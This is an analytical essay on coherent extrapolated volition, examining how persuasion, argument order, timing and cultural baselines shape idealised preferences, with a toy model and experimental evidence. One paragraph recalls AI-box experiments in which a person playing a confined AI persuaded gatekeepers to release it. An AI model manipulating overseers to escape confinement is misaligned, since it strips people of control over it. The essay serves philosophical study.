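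In a 2012 online discussion of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), one participant said that persuading people alters their extrapolated volition, because once persuaded they extrapolate differently. Another disagreed and returned to Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who asks for box A although the diamond he wants is in box B. This participant supposed that Fred needs to sell the diamond to buy food, and argued that even if we completely convinced him that box A is wonderfully shiny and that diamonds are evil, his volition would still be to get box B, sell the diamond and stay alive. The reply was that this was only a guess.

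That guess seems good if Fred is hungry. He wants the diamond as a means of staying alive, and he still wants to live whatever he has come to think of diamonds, so the extrapolation can work from that desire. But suppose he has plenty to eat and wants the diamond because it is beautiful. A preacher persuades him that owning beautiful things is vain, and he stops wanting it. Fred has no remaining purpose that the diamond would serve. The extrapolation might bring back his love of beautiful things or confirm that he has outgrown it, and the food example doesn't help us predict which.

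Even a lie about means can change what a person values, and that change can remain after the lie is corrected. Suppose the lie about closures leads Ana to volunteer for a farmers' group for a year, where she comes to care more about family property for its own sake. Correcting the lie at the start of the extrapolation would remove her false belief but not the concern that developed from it. Full information therefore removes all the effects of a false belief only if the belief hasn't yet changed what she cares about, or if the extrapolation would also undo that change.

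### A model with two arguments

A toy model shows how a campaign that changes values could decide the result. Let w be the weight Ana gives to equality, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to family property. She starts at 0.5. Argument A presents inheritance from the heir's side and moves w halfway from its current value to 0.8. Argument B presents it from the side of the parents who built the farm and moves w halfway to 0.2. Each argument works only on people whose weight is within 0.4 of its target, so A works on people at 0.4 or above, and B on people at 0.6 or below.

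At 0.5, either argument can move Ana. If she hears A first, her weight rises to 0.65, which is 0.45 away from B's target, so B no longer works on her. Hearing A again raises her weight to 0.725, then to about 0.76, and more repetition brings it as close to 0.8 as we like. If she hears B first, her weight drops to 0.35, where A no longer works, and repetition takes it towards 0.2. She can hear the same two arguments any number of times and end up with nearly opposite priorities, depending on which she hears first.

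| Weight at the start | Result if A comes first | Result if B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Now suppose a campaign puts argument A to Ana once, a month before the extrapolation. She then starts the extrapolation at 0.65 instead of 0.5 and ends at 0.8, whichever argument it begins with. Without the campaign, she would have ended at 0.8 if it began with A and at 0.2 if it began with B, so the campaign changes the result only if the extrapolation begins with B.

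In this model, many campaigns would not change where people end up. If a campaign moves someone from 0.70 to 0.75, they still end at 0.8, as they would have without it. Small changes matter only near 0.4 and 0.6, where they can matter a great deal. Suppose 100 people are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 40 will end at 0.2, about 40 will end at 0.8, and the result for the 20 in the middle depends on the order. If a campaign raises everyone's weight by 0.02, the numbers become 38, 42 and 20, so a shift that would barely show up in a survey changes the prospects of four people.

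If we remove the limit of 0.4, so that both arguments work on everybody, and the extrapolation alternates between them, earlier campaigns stop mattering. Each argument halves the distance between any two people who hear it, so after ten arguments a person who started at 0 and one who started at 1 are only about 0.001 apart. But their weight keeps changing for as long as the extrapolation runs, rising to about 0.6 after each hearing of A and falling to about 0.4 after each hearing of B. Whoever decides when to stop therefore determines what Ana values, because the result depends on which argument came last.

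Taking the average would avoid the choice of a stopping point and remove the effect of Ana's starting point, but the result would still depend on how often she hears each argument. The average is 0.5 if she hears A and B equally often, and 0.6 if she hears A twice for each time she hears B.

The experiments don't clearly favour either version. Coppock found parallel movements, which suggest that arguments still work on people who are far from an argument's conclusion. Slothuus's result for people with strong values fits the version with a limit better. Neither researcher followed people through nearly enough argument to show where they would end up.

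The model is also too simple because it has only two arguments. Suppose a third argument, C, worked on everyone and moved them halfway to 0.5. After the campaign, C would take Ana from 0.65 to 0.575, where B could reach her again, so the campaign would not have settled the matter. Yudkowsky gives an example in which further development similarly removes an uncertainty. Someone may be unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if she were a nicer person. He adds that extrapolating a person's wish to be better can increase the spread, or unpredictability, of the result, because many other decisions may depend on what sort of person she decides to become.

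### Running every order

A commenter, Marcello, raised this difficulty in 2008, during Yudkowsky's series of posts on ethics. He argued that small accidents could greatly affect how someone's views develop. For example, a person's mood when she hears some arguments could influence which ones she comes to trust. He therefore saw no particular reason to expect an extrapolation to be coherent. Richard Chappell made a related objection. Suppose that arguments could correct Bob's views on abortion in several ways, each leaving him with a different conclusion that no further argument would shift. There would then seem to be no fact about which conclusion his original morality implied. Ana is in Bob's position at 0.5.

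Yudkowsky accepted that something like this could happen. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he wrote that people are not very coherent to begin with, and that hearing things in different orders might send them into "distinct attractors", or end states that are hard to leave once they get close. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Yudkowsky would need a way to tell approved orders from unapproved ones if his approval of the outcome depended on the order.

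Choosing the order in which someone should hear arguments is harder than distinguishing facts from drugs as influences on her values. Ana may think that A and B are both honest arguments that deserve a hearing but have no view about which should come first. She could say that the more important one should, but the arguments are themselves about which of her concerns is more important.

Yudkowsky's main idea for dealing with this was to have the AI search all the orders instead of picking one, combine the results, and see how far they agree. He similarly told Marcello that an AI should act only where there is coherence. He had already said in 2004 that when an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

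This works well for Ana before the campaign. Half the orders take her to 0.8 and half to 0.2, so the AI finds no agreement and leaves the tax alone, which seems right if her values don't settle the question. After the campaign, every order takes her to 0.8, so the AI finds complete agreement and acts on it. The AI is right about Ana as she is now, but the orders agree only because a campaigner reached her first, and the results don't show that.

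The same thing can happen to a whole population. Suppose 60 of 100 people have weights above 0.6 and the other 40 are at 0.5. Without a campaign, the 60 end at 0.8 whatever the order, and the 40 could end on either side. If supporters of A reach the 40 first, all 100 will end at 0.8 and the AI will find unanimity, but if supporters of B do, it will find a firm split of 60 to 40.

Supporters of B might be satisfied with the split. Yudkowsky says it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it, which is a sensible precaution against an AI that acts too readily. But if the AI does nothing when people disagree, those who like things as they are can keep them that way by making enough people disagree firmly, without winning anyone's extrapolated agreement.

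Another way to deal with order is to present the arguments together. A critic of Yudkowsky suggested that sufficiently careful moral reasoning must at least not depend on the order of the arguments or the reasoner's mood. In the model, Ana can consider A and B at the same time and add up their effects. This takes her to exactly 0.5 from any weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so a campaign that had moved her from 0.5 to 0.55 would make no difference. A campaign that had moved her to 0.65 would still make a difference, because B would no longer have any effect and A alone would take her to 0.8. By the same reasoning, bringing the farmer along would help Ana only if she were still willing to listen to him.

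The all-orders approach also needs a list of the influences to be ordered. In the same comments, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether hitting someone with an iron rod was an argument, and whether lying dead and decaying was coherent. The question is partly a joke, but extrapolations in which Ana dies would agree closely with each other. Someone has to exclude them before looking for agreement, and that requires the same judgement about legitimate influences that Yudkowsky already had to make.

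There are also far too many orders to try them all. Ten arguments can come in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty in more than two quintillion. An AI would probably have to sample the orders and treat agreement among most of them as good enough. This would give persuaders another way to influence the result without talking to Ana: they could write more versions of their argument. With three versions of A and one of B, three-quarters of the orders begin with a version of A, and for Ana at 0.5 the first argument determines the outcome. If A's supporters write six more versions, the share rises to nine-tenths. The AI could count all the versions as one argument, but it would then need a way to decide when two arguments are the same.

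Some people accept that extrapolation depends on such details and aren't troubled by it. One reader imagined a thousand copies of a thoughtful person living comfortably together and discussing what an AI should do until a large majority agreed on a plan. He expected slightly different versions of this procedure to reach different results, and said he would be happy with the result of a randomly chosen version. That is reasonable if nearly all the results would be good. But a campaign does not choose at random. Ana might accept a coin toss between 0.8 and 0.2 but still object if somebody had weighted the coin.

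### Order effects in experiments

Real people's moral judgements do depend on order, at least in the short term. Most of the early evidence came from people with no training in philosophy. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a reply, known as the expertise defence, that we can't infer from the instability of lay people's judgements that trained philosophers' judgements are unstable too. This matters for idealised preferences because philosophers have already done some of what an extrapolation is supposed to do. They have thought for a long time about these cases and know the main arguments.

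In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested the defence on professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Participants judged hypothetical cases in different orders. The cases concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, the role of luck in blame, and the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means can be worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the cases affected judgements by a similar amount in all three groups.

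The researchers then asked about the general principles behind the cases. The philosophers' answers also depended substantially on the order in which they had seen the cases, even though those who had seen a pair in different orders had by then considered the same material. This is a problem for Rawls's method, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. Someone who has just condemned one act may feel bound by consistency to condemn a similar one, and then adopt a principle that explains both verdicts. If he had begun with the other case, he might have approved of both acts and adopted a different principle.

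*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) looked at whether reflection helps. The study compared hundreds of academics who had graduate degrees in philosophy with academics in other fields. One set of questions used two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. In the other, someone can save the five by pushing or dropping a person in front of the trolley. The researchers varied which version came first.

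The other set of questions used versions of a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. A programme that certainly saves 200 of them is the same as one in which 400 certainly die. Yet in their original 1981 study, 72 per cent chose this programme over a gamble when the description mentioned lives saved, and only 22 per cent did when it mentioned deaths. In the 2015 study, both wording and order substantially affected the philosophers' answers, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions or descriptions of the case did not reduce the effects, and neither did expertise on the issues.

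These results make it harder to attribute order effects to haste or ignorance alone, but they don't show that philosophers who saw the cases in different orders would still disagree a year later. Answers in the kidney study varied from day to day without any persuasion, so an effect measured in one sitting may also disappear by the next. If it did, the alternating version of the model would be closer to the truth than the version in which the first argument determines the outcome. To test this, researchers would have to bring the same people back repeatedly, give each group the order that the other had seen first, and check whether the groups' answers converged. They would also have to use real arguments about things people care about, because trolley cases have little bearing on most people's lives.

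### When to read a person's values

If the result of an extrapolation depends on its starting point, it also depends on when the extrapolation begins. Yudkowsky has run experiments in which he played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade another person to let it out. One commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* recalled that two people had been adamant that they would refuse but let it out anyway. Beforehand they would probably have regarded this as a serious moral failure, but they presumably thought it was right when they did it. Someone trying to act on these two people's values would therefore have kept the AI in the box before the conversation and released it afterwards.

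In the same discussion, Tom McCabe asked whether an AI should extrapolate humanity's wishes once, when it is first switched on, or keep recalculating them as people change. He imagined that some outside power had reprogrammed everybody to enjoy both murdering and being murdered. An AI that kept its original extrapolation would have to stop people from doing what they now wanted, or change them back. If it recalculated, it might create more people so that there could be more murders. McCabe thought that Yudkowsky's proposal implied recalculating. If so, a change too deep for any argument to reverse would alter what the AI extrapolated. Yudkowsky does say that our extrapolated volition may change as we grow up and make more decisions, though he seems to have had in mind choices that humanity has yet to make, not attacks on its values.

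A single reading on a date everyone knows would reward campaigning just before it, because the effect would not need to last. If the effect on Ana's weight faded to about a seventh of its original size, as the language models' effect on policy attitudes did, her weight would fall from 0.65 back to about 0.52, where B could reach her again. A campaigner with a limited budget would therefore do best to spend it in the final week.

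The people in charge could keep the date secret, or they could choose a past date so that nobody could campaign to influence the result. Another commenter made a similar suggestion, which was to define human values by what happened before an AI began to run, so that the AI couldn't change people to suit itself. However, whoever had been most persuasive before the chosen date would keep that advantage permanently. Anything people learned about morality afterwards would count only if the extrapolation reached it independently. A reading from 1800 would include many people who accepted slavery, and we would have to rely on the extrapolation to change their views.

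Averaging repeated readings makes short campaigns less effective. Suppose an AI reads Ana's weight once a year for ten years and finds 0.5 nine times and 0.65 once. The average is 0.515, and an extrapolation from there still depends on the order, so the AI would leave the tax alone. But if the AI acts on the latest reading each time, persuaders have a reason to keep campaigning indefinitely and to make people hard to win back. In the model, supporters of A would benefit from getting Ana past 0.6, where B stops working, and then leaving her alone. In real life, they could get the same result by persuading her not to talk to supporters of B.

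Another possibility is to count a person's values across her whole life. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a view of this kind, summarised in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). He considers choices that we know are likely to change our values, such as having a child. Someone who doesn't much want to be a parent may know that she would be devoted to the child once it arrived, and she has to decide whether to follow her present values or the ones she would have then. Pettigrew proposes that we think of a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them.

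On this view, the present self must give some weight to future selves, because they will live with the consequences, and it may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. Perhaps it may give its own values a little more weight. Pettigrew says that these duties leave a good deal of freedom, since they don't fix exactly how much weight each self should get. So someone who doesn't currently want a child can rationally adopt one out of regard for their future selves who will want one.

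If an extrapolation began from such an average, persuasion would have the most effect when it was early and permanent. Suppose we count Ana's values from the age of 20 to 80, give every year the same weight, and assume that persuasion moves her from 0.5 to 0.8 for the rest of her life. Persuading her at 70 raises her lifetime average to only 0.55, compared with 0.70 at 40 and 0.80 at 20. A youth movement would therefore change the average far more than a last-minute advertising campaign. Giving more weight to past selves would further reduce the effect of late persuasion, but it would also protect whatever she was taught as a child.

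Future selves raise a further problem, because which ones Ana will have depends on what other people do to her now. The parent in Pettigrew's example also has future selves that depend on a present choice, but she makes that choice herself. If a persuader may count the selves he is about to create, his success will count in his favour, since they will all be glad that he succeeded. We could count only the selves that result from legitimate changes, but we would first need to settle which changes are legitimate.

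Pettigrew's view is more useful to Ana herself, for instance when she decides whether to join the movement for equality. He mentions research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit the society they move to, and six months of weekly meetings might change Ana in a similar way. She can foresee this and give some weight to the values she would come to hold, but that doesn't entitle the movement's organisers to make the decision for her.

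The AI could also check for the effects of a campaign. It would reconstruct Ana as she was beforehand, run the extrapolation from both v and T(v), and act only where the two results agreed. In the model, the earlier Ana could end at either 0.8 or 0.2, so the AI would leave the tax alone even though the later Ana ends at 0.8 in every order. This would protect her from the campaign, but it would also set aside a good argument she was glad to have heard if the earlier Ana might never have accepted it. The AI would also have to know which influences to remove, and why it should go back to before the campaign rather than to before she joined her party or before her parents first talked about the farm at dinner.

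## Whether a culturally neutral starting point can exist

If we went back to before Ana's parents talked about the farm, we would remove one thing her family taught her, but she would still have learned from other people what it means to own something and what counts as a good reason. If we kept going back, we would eventually reach an infant with no view of inheritance.

A theory of Ana's own good can stop long before that, because it is meant to start from Ana, including her upbringing. The difficulty comes when one result has to serve people with different upbringings, as it would if a parliament or Yudkowsky's AI acted on it. Suppose Ana's neighbour Sina grew up abroad, in a village where land belongs to extended families. Nobody there can sell land or leave it to a child, and the head of each family decides who works which plot. Sina finds the argument about inheritance tax odd, because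 Ana and her friend both assume that a farm belongs to one person until she dies. A procedure that began by asking how heavily to tax inheritances would already have excluded Sina's view.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

A starting point is culture-free if it contains nothing learned from a culture. It is even-handed if it gives no culture's views an advantage in the result. It is acceptable to all if people from every culture would agree to use it.

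A starting point can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. Pilots and air traffic controllers around the world have agreed to use English, although it isn't culture-free and gives native speakers an advantage. Our numerals came from India through the Arab world, so they aren't culture-free either, but they don't give Indian merchants an advantage. A coin toss between Ana's system of land ownership and Sina's would be even-handed, but both women would probably refuse it.

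Even-handedness is the hardest to define. It can't mean that every culture's views do equally well, since some views rest on mistakes that full information would correct. It is also unclear what we should treat equally. Suppose 100 people belong to three cultures with 60, 30 and 10 members. Members give equality an average weight of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively, and give the rest to family property. Equality's overall weight is 0.45 if each person counts equally and 0.6 if each culture does, so family property comes out ahead in the first case and equality in the second. Members of the largest culture will probably find it obvious that people should count equally, but members of the smallest may reply that they would then lose every time.

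### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about neutral starting points could argue as follows:

1. An extrapolation needs values to start from, a stock of arguments to apply to them, and a standard for telling good reasoning from bad.
2. People learn each of these within some culture.
3. Whatever people learn within a culture favours that culture's views.
4. So every extrapolation favours some culture, and no starting point is neutral.

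The first premise is hard to deny. Brandt tried to use only facts and logic, but Velleman objected that somebody still has to choose how to present the facts. Yudkowsky accepts the premise too. He says nobody can ask what humanity wants without first defining the question well enough to get an answer, and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

The second premise is mostly true. Children dislike pain without being taught to, but they have to learn what a tax is and why someone might think it unfair. However, people in several cultures may learn the same thing independently. Confucius and the Jewish sage Hillel, for example, both taught their followers not to do to others what they would hate to suffer themselves.

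The third premise is the weak one, as the numerals show. We can't infer whom a standard favours from where it came from. The premise is sometimes true, though. A procedure that counts only the reasons people can state puts Sina's relatives at a disadvantage, because they learned how to treat land by watching their elders and might think it rude to ask for a justification. We would have to examine each standard separately. Without the third premise, the argument shows only that no starting point is culture-free.

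Alasdair MacIntyre defended something close to the third premise for standards of reasoning. In *After Virtue*, he described a quarrel about taxes. One man has worked hard to buy a small house and educate his children, and thinks no one may take what he earned fairly. The other is struck by how arbitrarily wealth is distributed, and thinks justice requires taxes to help the poor. MacIntyre thought they had no common standard for weighing the two claims. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that standards of rational justification belong to traditions, and that there is no standpoint outside all traditions from which to judge them. Liberalism, on his account, began as an attempt to provide such a standpoint and became another tradition. He observed that people in liberal public life have to present their views of the good as preferences. Under an idealised-preference theory,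 Sina would have to present her family's claim to its land in the same way, though she doesn't think of it as something she prefers.

MacIntyre denied that this leads to relativism. Members of a tradition may recognise problems that they can't solve with their own resources. If a rival tradition offers a solution and explains why they were stuck, they have good reason, by their own standards, to accept the rival as superior. To see this, somebody has to learn the rival way of thinking like a second first language. Sina, who has lived with both systems of land ownership, may therefore be a better judge of them than a designer with a supposedly neutral list of criteria. But such a crisis can take generations, and many traditions may never have one that a rival could resolve.

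### Starting from everyone alive today

Yudkowsky would start from the billions of people alive when the AI is built. He thinks its programmers deserve no larger say than anyone else, and would leave later questions, such as whether to count chimpanzees, to the extrapolated majority.

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to ask whether people with opposed views could accept the same starting point. In it, al-Qaeda programmers are about to build a superintelligent AI, and are cautious enough to fear that they have misunderstood what is good. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless. They need advice he would accept because he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more, and to include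 the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims.

This shows at most that people who already doubt their own judgement might agree on a baseline. Yudkowsky sets aside anyone who wants to own the world, and says he doesn't know whether the people behind the remaining projects would find something to fight over. His imaginary programmers have a reason to agree because they expect everyone to become Muslim on reflection, but that reason may not last. A believer who thinks God has already settled the matter has no reason to submit it to humanity's reflection.

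Conquest and persecution also shaped today's population. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, cites the crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe, so a baseline of living people gives the Cathars no weight.

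Pressure can also change the views of people who survive it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government forced it to stop. In 1890, its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it, presumably sincerely, so nobody could detect the government's pressure by asking them what they value.

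One reply is that starting from any other population would be worse. To correct for the crusade, a designer would have to guess how many Cathars there would be today and what they would believe, and do the same for every other defeated group. His guesses would give him far more influence than a census would. That is a good reason to start from living people, but it doesn't make that baseline even-handed.

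### Preferences that fit the circumstances

People also adapt what they want to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation and distinguished it from deliberately learning to be content with what one has. The fox's preference changes without his awareness, so his lack of interest in grapes is poor evidence that he is better off without them.

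Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women near Mahabubnagar, in southern India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum would assess people's preferences against a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and having some control over their surroundings.

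In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warned against assuming that deprived people have distorted values. A woman who lets her husband eat first may want more food as much as anyone, and may have judged that she can't risk losing his support. Khader calls a preference "inappropriately adaptive" only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and they might give it up after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. Her test therefore depends partly on whether the person could be persuaded.

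Removing such preferences from the baseline would make it less dependent on past injustice, but someone has to define basic flourishing. Khader wants a minimal account developed through discussion across cultures, which makes it less likely to express one culture's ideals. It would still conflict with the ideals of a culture that regards self-denial as the best life for a wife.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, extend the worry to whole societies. Where officials are corrupt, it is sensible to rely on relatives and distrust strangers. Once people come to think this is right, their values help to keep the officials corrupt. An AI that learned these values would help people follow them. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through connections was common, and 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery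 or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. These figures describe what people see around them, which they may well dislike. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon thought that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable, which is better evidence about values.

Their remedy is a minimum standard that an AI must meet whatever people prefer. The AI should be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should adapt to local values only where it still meets that standard. They grant that this choice comes from a tradition, but argue that we can check each requirement against something other than majority opinion. For example, we can check accuracy against the world and lawfulness against how predictably officials apply the rules. They also say that pursuing almost any set of goals requires these things, and that two of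 them, accuracy and competence, are already part of Yudkowsky's idea of people who "knew more, thought faster".

This is a plausible case that the floor is more even-handed than most substantive values. But because the floor consists mainly of things useful for almost any goal, it leaves most conflicts between goals unresolved. Kazeev and Phan would presumably count Ana's disagreement with Sina as a legitimate trade-off above the floor. They expect the floor to stop an AI from endorsing caste segregation, but it may not, because officials can apply a segregation law predictably and an AI can describe it accurately and honestly.

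### Human nature before culture

We could try to avoid history by starting from what people are born with. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argues from genetics that people are born with a great deal in common. Suppose a complex piece of mental machinery needs six genes to work, and a tenth of people have each gene, independently of the others. Only one person in a million would have all six, so natural selection could hardly have favoured the combination. Complex machinery should therefore be nearly universal, as livers are, and people should differ mainly in simpler ways, such as how easily they get angry.

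Even if this is right, machinery for acquiring values is different from a set of values. Almost every infant can learn any human language, but none is born speaking one, so we couldn't find out what an infant would say by removing every language she might learn. Yudkowsky sees the same difficulty in extrapolating an infant's wishes. An AI that didn't assume a six-month-old should grow up might turn her into a super-infant, because the idea that infants should become ordinary adults comes from genes and parents and isn't in her mind.

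Carlsmith makes a similar point about older children. A parent who wants to teach her son to share might worry that he is a follower of Ayn Rand at heart and would reject altruism on reflection, but there may be no fact about what he is at heart. Carlsmith describes a young child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, so asking what he would endorse doesn't let his parents avoid shaping him.

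A defender could start from the few things that nearly all people want without much teaching, such as food, company and freedom from pain. This starting point would rule out many terrible outcomes. But it would not settle Ana's question of how to weigh the wish to provide for one's children against resentment at unequal treatment, because both are plausibly part of human nature.

### What all cultures share

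Another option is to accept what people have learned but use only what every culture teaches. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for such common ground in ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies. They searched for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid.

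This agreement is impressive, although the researchers looked only for behaviour that their theory predicted people would approve of, and many of the ethnographers were outsiders. But the list includes helping relatives and respecting possession as well as dividing resources, so both sides of Ana's argument can appeal to it. Societies that approve of all seven behaviours can still rank them differently.

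They can also disagree about what a shared value requires. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96 per cent of research participants came from Western industrialised countries with 12 per cent of the world's population, and argues that these people are often unusual. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Western students usually offer close to half. When Henrich and other researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from about 26 to 58 per cent. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates burdensome obligations.

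So people who agree that sharing should be fair may not all divide Yudkowsky's pie into thirds. Most of the persuasion experiments described earlier also took place in Britain and North America, so they are weak evidence about how people elsewhere respond to arguments.

The Christian writer C. S. Lewis thought the common ground was more than an overlap. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he called it the Tao, an objective moral law that all the world's cultures had recognised, and listed quotations from many of them in an appendix. Carlsmith explains that Lewis thought all worthwhile moral reform must come from within the Tao. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son the same, is initiating him into something that binds them both. If he only thinks the belief would be useful for his son to have, he is conditioning him. Lewis feared that a future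 generation would gain complete control over its descendants' values and no longer feel bound by the Tao. Carlsmith notes that these "conditioners" closely resemble the programmers in Yudkowsky's proposal.

If Lewis were right, designers could start from the Tao without imposing their own culture, since they would be under the same law as everyone else. Carlsmith replies that a frightening picture of life without objective morality is not evidence that objective morality exists. He also thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad, because without the Tao it would cover every parent and friend who influences what others care about. But he agrees that people who reject objective morality have trouble saying how moral teaching differs from conditioning.

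As a starting point, the Tao has the same limitation as Curry's list. Lewis's appendix includes both duties to children and the law of justice, the two things Ana is trying to weigh. Lewis also believed that only people who had grasped the spirit of traditional morality could extend it. That would exclude many critics of tradition from the discussion and leave the remaining participants to judge who had grasped it.

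### A fair discussion

A way of discussing values might be neutral even if no set of values is. The American political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polls, which carry out a short extrapolation with real people to find out what the public would think under better conditions. The organisers question a random sample of people and invite them to spend a weekend together. Participants read briefing materials that set out competing arguments, talk in small groups with moderators, put questions to experts, and then answer the original questions again.

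Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* describes a Danish poll in 2000 on joining the euro. Support rose from 45 to 56 per cent and opposition from 37 to 43 per cent, so nearly all of the undecided 18 per cent took a side. At least a fifth of participants changed their minds more than once during the event. A few weeks later, Denmark voted against the euro by 53 per cent to 47. The poll's supporters could say that participants had learned what other voters had missed, and its critics that the organisers had influenced them.

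In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) took a small sample of questions from deliberative polls on which participants' opinions had changed and examined which cultural outlook each change favoured. Participants tended to move towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist positions, meaning roughly that they became more concerned with people beyond their own country, more favourable to equality, and more willing to put shared interests before individual ones. Because the sample left out questions on which opinion stayed the same, it can't show how strong the tendency is across everything people discussed.

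The strongest shifts were on factual statements, where opinion moved moderately in a cosmopolitan and collectivist direction. This suggests that some of what looks like a change in values may be a change in beliefs. If participants began with false beliefs that favoured nationalists, correcting them would help cosmopolitans without being unfair. But the organisers might have chosen facts that favoured cosmopolitans. To tell which had happened, one could ask people with opposing outlooks to write separate sets of briefing materials, randomly assign each participant one set, and see whether opinion still moved the same way.

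The format of a discussion may itself affect participants' values. Gastil and colleagues note that deliberative theorists openly favour rigorous argument and democratic relations between participants, but presume that ideal discussion is otherwise neutral between ideologies and cultural values. In Sina's village, the head of a family speaks for its members. At a deliberative poll, he and his youngest niece would have an equal say. People who spend a weekend treating each other as equals might well come away more favourable to equality, whatever arguments they heard.

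Discussion within the groups seems fairer than critics feared. *Deliberative Distortions* examines 2,601 pairings of a discussion group with an issue, from 21 deliberative polls. Groups did not routinely become more uniform or more extreme, or move towards the views of their socially advantaged members. If anything, they moved very slightly away from those views. This is good evidence against one kind of cultural dominance, but advantaged people could still have influenced the briefing materials or the choice of questions.

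Who takes part in a discussion also matters. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* describes a study that randomly assigned people to small groups to test how a group's composition affected its members' views on US fiscal policy. Members seem to have persuaded each other, with no sign of the drift to extremes that small-group research usually finds. Random assignment prevents anyone from choosing groups to get a particular result, but it can't add people from outside the sample. A poll of Ana's country, for example, would include very few people like Sina.

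Whether opinions move is not in itself a sign of bias or neutrality. Han, Fishkin and Luskin point out in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change* that many people can change their minds without changing the average, if about as many move in each direction. A better sign of fairness would be that good arguments move people more than bad ones. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports some evidence for this. The support that participants expressed in discussion predicted how their group's opinion would shift, and the link was stronger when they justified their statements well, but not when they made new arguments.

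MacIntyre would ask whose standard of justification this was. If researchers give high marks for stating a general principle and low marks for citing an ancestor's example, their results might show only that people who share a standard respond to it. Answering him would require repeating the study with raters from several traditions to see whether they picked out the same statements.

### Convergence from different starting points

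We could extrapolate from many baselines instead of looking for a single neutral one. These might include Ana, Sina, people alive in 1800, and a population that had never experienced a particular conquest. If they all reached the same conclusion about land, nobody would need to decide which baseline was fairest. Yudkowsky considers a similar test for definitions of volition. He thinks different starting definitions might lead to one endpoint or several, and doesn't mind several as long as each would be a nice place to live.

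Forethought gives several reasons not to expect much convergence. One is that much of today's agreement is about things like health and wealth, which help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks well-being is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what one wants can both support a hospital. If technology later allowed each to create exactly the life they thought best, the two lives might have little in common.

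People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who have each gone 10 metres from the same spot and are still close together, but may be far apart after 100 miles. If two people start a metre apart and each take one-metre steps in random directions, they are typically about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and about 140 metres apart after 10,000.

Past moral progress doesn't show that people who start with different values would reach the same ones through reflection. We think history has moved towards better values partly because it has moved towards ours. According to Forethought, modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values might also have spread because they help industrial economies grow, or because of pressure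 to conform for the sake of peace and trade. None of these explanations gives us reason to expect further reflection to continue the trend.

Forethought's most general argument is that, if there is no objective moral truth, people have to choose a procedure for reflection. They have to decide how much to trust their intuitions, how much to value simplicity, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to depart from their original views. Different choices will probably lead to different conclusions. People usually adopt idealised-preference theories because they doubt that anything in ethics is objectively correct, so it would be awkward for them to claim that one procedure is.

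In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that people who reject moral realism can usually translate talk of the "correct" moral view into talk of the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. The translation works less well here because a correct view, if there is one, is the same for Ana and Sina, whereas each of them may have her own ideal preferences.

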